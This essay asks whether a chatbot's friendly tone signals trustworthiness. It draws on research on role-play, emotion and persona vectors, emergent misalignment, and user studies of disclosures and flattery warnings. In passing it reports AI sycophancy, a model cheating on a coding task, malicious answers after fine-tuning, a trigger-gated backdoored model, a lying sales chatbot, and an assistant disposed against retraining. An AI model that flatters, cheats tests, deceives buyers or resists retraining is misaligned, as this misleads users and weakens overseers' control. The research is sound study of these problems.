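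Reputation therefore protects users best against faults that become public. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mention that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, which had looked good in the company's own trial, after widespread reports of excessive flattery.

A well-known company has a strong reason to stop its chatbot from insulting people or stealing their card details, because customers would notice. It has less reason to fix bad advice that nobody traces back to the chatbot, or flattery that people enjoy. Its reputation is also weak evidence about others who use its model. Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam workers who used ChatGPT to polish their messages, and OpenAI's reputation did not protect the people who received them.

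### Is the chatbot playing a kind character?

A chatbot might still be trustworthy if something like concern for the user produced its kind words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it is better to think of a chatbot as playing a character. In the simplest kind of chatbot, the developer starts the conversation with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The model then continues the dialogue as that character plausibly would. Companies use these descriptions, along with fine-tuning, to make the character friendly and polite. On this view, a chatbot says "I'm so sorry" because a friendly, polite character plausibly would.

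A language model doesn't settle on one character in advance, whereas an actor usually knows who he is playing. Shanahan and his co-authors compare this to a game in which one player thinks of an object and others try to guess it. A person should stick with the same object throughout. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and it may name a different object if the player regenerates its final answer. In the same way, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and what the user types can bring out one that the developer didn't intend. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly threatened some users and told others that it loved them.

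The same model can also play a crook. Shanahan and colleagues imagine that someone sets up a chatbot to overcharge people for cars. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To cheat both, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. It could be charming to both, but one person could pose as each buyer in separate conversations and compare the answers. That would be difficult with a human dealer who remembers faces.

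Shanahan and his co-authors focus on models before fine-tuning, and say it is unclear how well the idea of role-play fits models that have gone through reinforcement learning, as today's chatbots have. They also warn that role-play can do real harm. Someone who sends money to a chatbot that is only playing a swindler still loses the money.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can partly test what lies behind a chatbot's kind words by looking inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a *vector* for each emotion, a pattern of numbers whose strength they could measure as the model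 processed other text. They could also add the vector to the model's activations, which is called *steering*, and see how its replies changed.

They tested eight messages in which the user's feelings differed from those expected in the reply. One user was afraid of AI, another had just lost his job, and another called the last answer useless. In all eight cases, the "loving" vector became much more active just before the reply began. The pattern of emotions at that point also predicted the emotions in the reply well, with a correlation of 0.87.

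The vectors respond to more than a message's tone. In one test, a user reported taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, though the user sounded equally happy both times. The model's activations reflected a danger the user hadn't mentioned, which is part of what we would expect of a concerned person.

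But the same vectors are active for the user's emotions and for those of characters in stories, so an active "loving" vector shows that love is relevant to the text, not that the model loves the user. Sofroniew's team looked for an emotional state that belongs to the chatbot's character and lasts through a conversation, and found no convincing evidence of one, though their methods could have missed it. A woman who cares about her friend still cares while they discuss train times, but in one conversation with a confused user, the "loving" vector was active in the patient, caring parts of the model's text and not in the businesslike parts.

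A more active "loving" vector isn't always good for the user either. One user claimed their paintings predicted the future. The model normally suggested counting the paintings that hadn't come true and testing the claim with a dated picture. When the researchers steered it towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the belief. Steering it away from "loving" made its replies less sycophantic but harsher.

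Robert Frank's account of emotions as guarantees also works only if other people can see those emotions. In a programming task that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated 30% of the time. When the researchers steered it towards "desperate", it cheated every time. Yet in the example they describe, its text showed no clear sign of desperation. An internal state can therefore change what a chatbot does without changing its tone.

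These results come from one company's study of its own model. The researchers review studies from 2025 that found similar emotion patterns in other models, but *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) points out that most steering experiments are confined to a single text model, so there is little evidence that the effects transfer. Sofroniew and his colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns that influence the model's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's, and they don't claim that the model feels anything.

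### When every system sounds warm

At the station, warmth was informative because 80% of well-meaning strangers acted warmly and only 40% of ill-meaning ones did. Suppose a woman is choosing among chatbots, and 70% of them are well-meaning, meaning they reliably serve their users' interests. If training has made 95% of both the well-meaning and the ill-meaning chatbots sound warm, the likelihood ratio is 95/95, or 1, so hearing a warm reply leaves the probability that a chatbot is well-meaning at 70%.

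Of 1,000 such systems, 665 are warm and well-meaning and 285 are warm and ill-meaning. The chance that a warm one means well is 665/950, which is still 70%. A cold system would also have a 70% chance of meaning well, so warmth isn't a bad sign, but she can't learn anything about a system's intentions from its tone.

The two percentages may not be exactly equal, but she can't learn much from warmth when nearly every system has it. Even if all 50 cold systems were ill-meaning, only 700 of the 950 warm ones (about 74%) would be well-meaning.

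### Do kind words and kind acts go together in training?

A good reply to this argument is that training a model to use kind words might make it behave better in other ways. Language models learn from human text, in which people who write kindly may also tend to act kindly.

The best-known evidence that traits can spread like this concerns bad behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). So the model seems to have learned from what the code implied about its author, not just from the code.

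Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice didn't have this effect. The OpenAI researchers found a pattern in the model's activations that they call a "toxic persona". It is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models less malicious.

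Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. In their account, each example in this later training makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would have written that example.

To see what this implies for warmth, suppose that a model could imitate a caring friend, a flatterer or a curt expert. When a user makes a mistake, the friend warmly corrects it 80% of the time and warmly agrees with it 10% of the time. The flatterer does the reverse. The expert warmly corrects it 10% of the time and never agrees with it. If the model treats training examples as evidence about the character, one example changes the probabilities as follows:

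| What the model learns from | Caring friend | Flatterer | Curt expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A warm reply, whether or not it agrees | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| A warm correction | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| Warm agreement with the mistake | 17% | 83% | 0% |

The figures are invented, and real training only loosely resembles this calculation, but it illustrates why training on warmth alone may not select a caring character. Such training makes the curt expert less likely but doesn't make the friend any more likely relative to the flatterer. Training on examples of good conduct favors the friend over the flatterer.

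Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such traits with *persona vectors*. To find one, researchers start from a description of a trait and take the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For "evil", Chen's team contrasted instructions to be evil with instructions to be kind, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Marks and his co-authors report that the team also found vectors for sycophancy and for making things up, and that training data could strengthen or weaken them. This supports the idea that training changes a model's general character. But since sycophancy and evil have separate vectors, a model could probably become more flattering without becoming more malicious.

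Later work has strengthened the case that these traits come from human text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered individual patterns in four models, causing as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers to become misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

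Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it briefly on correct health advice. Its rate of malicious answers fell to 0.5%, although it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), training on examples that followed written ethical principles made a model safer even on types of harm that the researchers had left out of the training.

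These experiments trained models on good or bad conduct, not on a friendly tone. Studies of warmth itself are less encouraging. The warm models trained by Ibrahim and colleagues made more mistakes than the originals and refused harmful requests about as often. If a kinder tone had made the models better in general, we might have expected some improvement. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable characters were significantly more sycophantic in nine of 13 models. So warmth in training seems at least as likely to come with flattery as with honesty.

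The link between warmth and flattery or compliance may depend on the training examples. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that empathetic training makes models too compliant because warmth and compliance occur together in the training data. Training on conversations in which the assistant calmed a disagreeable user restored safety, even though the data contained no harmful requests or explicit refusals. A developer could probably make a chatbot both kind and firm this way, but a user couldn't tell from a friendly greeting whether the developer had.

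Traits also don't always spread evenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) recounts how Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger was present. The model became misaligned only with the trigger, so someone who tried it without the trigger would have had no warning.

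Even if warmth training makes chatbots better, it might not make warmth a useful cue. Suppose it raises the share of well-meaning chatbots from 70% to 80%. The woman choosing a chatbot should then trust chatbots more in general. But if 95% of both kinds still sound warm, the likelihood ratio is still 1, so a friendly tone can't help her tell them apart.

Developers may have a better cue than tone, though ordinary users can't use it because they see only the text. In Wang's experiments, the "toxic persona" pattern became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual tests detected any misalignment. A pattern like this could be a hard-to-fake sign, somewhat like the expressions that Frank thought people couldn't control.

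### Can a chatbot mean well at all?

Shanahan and his co-authors think it makes little sense to say that a chatbot literally has intentions. It can't deliberately deceive anyone, though it can play a character who does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* similarly argues that researchers should explain models' surprising behaviour by how they generalise from training data, without treating them as human.

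Marks and colleagues attribute intentions to the assistant character but not to the model. They think we can sensibly discuss what the assistant wants, just as readers can discuss what Hamlet wants even though he is only words on a page. Doing so helps them predict the assistant's behaviour. For example, an assistant that prefers not to answer harmful requests will probably also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

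It is unclear whether the model has goals beyond those of the character it plays. On one view, the model is like a monster wearing a friendly mask, with goals of its own, and a kind character is little evidence of what those goals are. On another, it is like a computer's operating system, which runs the character but has no goals. In that case the character's goals matter a great deal, but a charming character may still not be a good one. One question in a LessWrong discussion, *the persona selection model*, is whether models will become less like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning.

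Without settling this question, people can still assess how often a chatbot serves its users' interests, especially when the users couldn't tell if it didn't. The calculation with 1,000 systems used "well-meaning" in this sense, so it holds even if no chatbot has intentions.

The people behind a chatbot do have intentions in the ordinary sense. If a phone shop's owner tells a chatbot to recommend the most expensive phone, he intends to make customers spend more. Customers can't detect that intention from the chatbot's friendly tone, because he didn't write its replies and the tone may have come from training done before he opened the shop.

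## Can people learn to discount a chatbot's friendly tone?

If the phone shop's customers can't tell from a friendly tone whose interests the chatbot serves, they would do best to ignore the tone. That can be hard. Fogg and Nass found that a computer's praise cheered people up even when they knew it was meaningless.

Researchers have tried telling people that a chatbot is a machine, warning them about flattery, teaching them how chatbots work and redesigning the chatbots. Most of these experiments measured whether people resist flattery, persuasion or wrong answers. Few measured responses to tone itself, so much of the evidence is indirect.

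### Telling people that it's a machine

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether a notice telling people they were talking to an AI changed how 1,500 UK adults responded to a chatbot. They ran the experiment in July 2026, days before an EU rule requiring companies to give such notice took effect. Each participant discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side. Some saw no notice, while others saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. Participants moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without the notice and 13.1 points with it. The notice also didn't detectably change how warmly they felt towards the chatbot, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 5 points out of 100.

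People probably learned nothing new from the notice. In every group, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no notice falsely remembered seeing one. A label might matter more to the woman renting out a room, who can't tell whether a program wrote an applicant's email.

### Can reminders hurt lonely people?

New York and California require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Supporters of such laws expect people to grow less attached if they remember that the chatbot can't feel anything. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper, described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some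 confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and so won't judge them or tell everyone at school. Since confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer, a reminder could even strengthen the attachment.

They also worry that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone, and in extreme cases contribute to suicidal thoughts. Some users do find it painful to know they are talking to an AI. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman who feared losing her boyfriend told her companion chatbot she was sad to be talking to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. But she was already thinking about the chatbot being an AI, so her case can't show that reminders cause such sadness. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them.

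By contrast, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that chatbots which encourage users to confide make clear that they are not people, have no feelings and can't replace human care. It found that people who told companion chatbots more about themselves had lower well-being, though unhappy people may have more to confide. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, so the disagreement is only partial. A notice when someone signs up is less likely to hurt than one that interrupts a conversation about a bereavement.

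### Warning people about flattery

Most novices in an earlier experiment didn't notice that a chatbot was sycophantic. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether pointing it out helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. One group saw no banner. A second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI, which made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being. The table shows how much the two warnings changed people's ratings compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

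| Rating | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

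The researchers conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot but not its influence on them. The contrast is less clear than the paper's title suggests, because a fall of 0.09 is hardly smaller than a fall of 0.11. The researchers also set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the confidence intervals for feeling in the right extend to falls of 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings may therefore have helped slightly.

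They can't have helped much, though. If we assume that ratings of feeling in the right had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a fall of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale. In Cheng's earlier live chats, the gap between an agreeing and a disagreeing chatbot was 1.04 points.

The warnings also left people feeling just as understood, validated and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through these feelings, which a factual warning doesn't change. They also suggest that people may believe a general warning but think it applies to someone else. They tested neither explanation.

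### Telling people what the chatbot is for

A different kind of warning worked better. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal. These participants moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position, about half as far as the others. They argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale.

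This result suggests that people can revise an impression of warmth when they learn what a chatbot is meant to do. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose may have worked better than warning about flattery because the disclosure gave a definite fact about this chatbot, whereas the warning was only that the chatbot "may" agree. People may also find it easier to rethink a housing policy than their own behaviour in a quarrel. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether either explanation is right.

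Participants who saw the instructions also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest public health campaign might face the same reaction if it disclosed its chatbot's instructions. A dishonest operator can avoid that reaction by stating a false purpose, and the phone shop's owner is unlikely to volunteer that his chatbot pushes expensive phones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also caution that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclosures.

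### Teaching people about chatbots

*AI literacy* means knowing how AI systems work and being able to use them well. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried to improve it in 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All read a short introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, spent another three and a half minutes reading about how it works, its limits and how to use it wisely. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

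| | Introduction only | Longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct suggestions | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 56% | 49% |
| Ratio of the two | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The fall in accepting wrong suggestions was not statistically significant, but the fall in accepting correct ones was. The likelihood ratio in the last row didn't improve. The longer text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, although 36 students are too few to be sure. Similarly, TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau urged people to be sceptical of an AI's advice on classifying images, and people's performance tended to get worse.

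Other attempts have gone better. Puppart and Aru cite studies in which explicit reminders to verify an AI's answers, or a five-minute text about AI, reduced both kinds of mistake. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching students about AI helped them better manage their use of a language model in a science task.

People can also learn to write messages that invite less flattery. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 adults ranked objects by their usefulness for survival, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then revised it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to leave out their own assumptions, ask for criticism and request evidence. The chatbot was much less likely to repeat the second group's wrong choices in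 exactly the same positions, but its advice still included those choices about as often, and the group's final rankings were no better.

### Why literacy can help and still go with more reliance

The results of Yazan and colleagues' two experiments seem to conflict on AI literacy. In the quiz, participants who rated themselves as more familiar with AI were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, with about 50% higher odds of a correct answer for each standard deviation increase in the rating (p = 0.012). In the flood experiment, people with higher ratings were more likely to side with the assistant against the experts (p = 0.008), even though they trusted its competence and integrity less.

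Both experiments measured literacy in much the same way, so the difference in results more likely comes from the tasks. The quiz had right answers that people could look for. More literate people weren't significantly less likely to accept a wrong answer on the quiz (p = 0.372), so they may have done better mainly by finding the right option once they had doubts. The flood question had no right answer. Someone could find the assistant's arguments convincing and change her mind without trusting the assistant. The researchers would count that as reliance even though it wouldn't be a mistake.

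They also suggest that people who rate their own literacy highly may overrate their ability to judge an AI's advice. This is plausible because Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which AI-literate people overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. Both of Yazan's experiments measured literacy without teaching it, so other differences between participants could also explain either result.

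### Changing the chatbot

Developers could make chatbots plainer so that users have less warmth to discount, but the evidence that this would help is mixed. People in the quiz agreed less often with the neutral chatbot's wrong answers than with the warm one's, but the plainest assistant in the flood experiment was the most persuasive. Kadambi's participants also felt less close to the least warm versions and found them more frustrating, and someone who wants comfort may stop using a chatbot that doesn't offer any.

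Removing every phrase that sounds human could also remove some useful ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that expressed uncertainty, such as with "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. A chatbot that hedges everything would lose this benefit, because people could no longer use its hedges to tell which answers are less reliable.

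These experiments were too short to show how manner affects attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks as they used a chatbot with text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both the format and the type of conversation influenced how emotionally dependent people became. People who already trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it became more dependent, so a manner that suits most users may still be risky for some.

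Another approach is to slow people down. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists designs that delay the AI's recommendation or ask people to decide first. These designs interrupt the user, which is annoying for someone who just wants help with a letter. Deciding first can also backfire if people tell the chatbot what they decided, since Koyuturk's participants passed on their mistakes that way. The man with last night's rice would do better to decide privately and then ask a neutral question. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

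A chatbot could also question the user's reasoning. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of sycophancy in moral decisions, recommends "calibrated friction" over unconditional agreement. Like Naveed and Fain's accurate version, such a chatbot might please its users less.

Being more careful may not be enough either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Paying people who used the AI to be accurate raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right.

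### What to look for besides warmth

Instead of relying on tone, users can check a chatbot's sources. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* found that explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions more, while sources helped them accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones. But checking takes time and works only if the sources are good. In the quiz, visiting ordinary websites didn't detectably improve accuracy. Consulting another AI tool did, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading, so checking may work better on everyday questions.

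Willingness to disagree is another possible cue. A user could describe a quarrel to a chatbot from her own side, then start a new conversation and describe it from the other person's. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of reliable chatbots would blame the same person both times, but only 30% of flattering ones would. A consistent verdict is then three times as likely from a reliable chatbot as from a flattering one. If she first thought that 70% of chatbots were reliable, she could be about 88% confident that one that passed was reliable, whereas a friendly greeting would have left her confidence at 70%.

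These experiments didn't test whether people can use this cue. People might misread it, since participants in the studies that Hedrih describes saw disagreeable chatbots as biased and sycophantic ones as fair. A chatbot can also pass this check by being consistently wrong, or by blaming both people equally every time.
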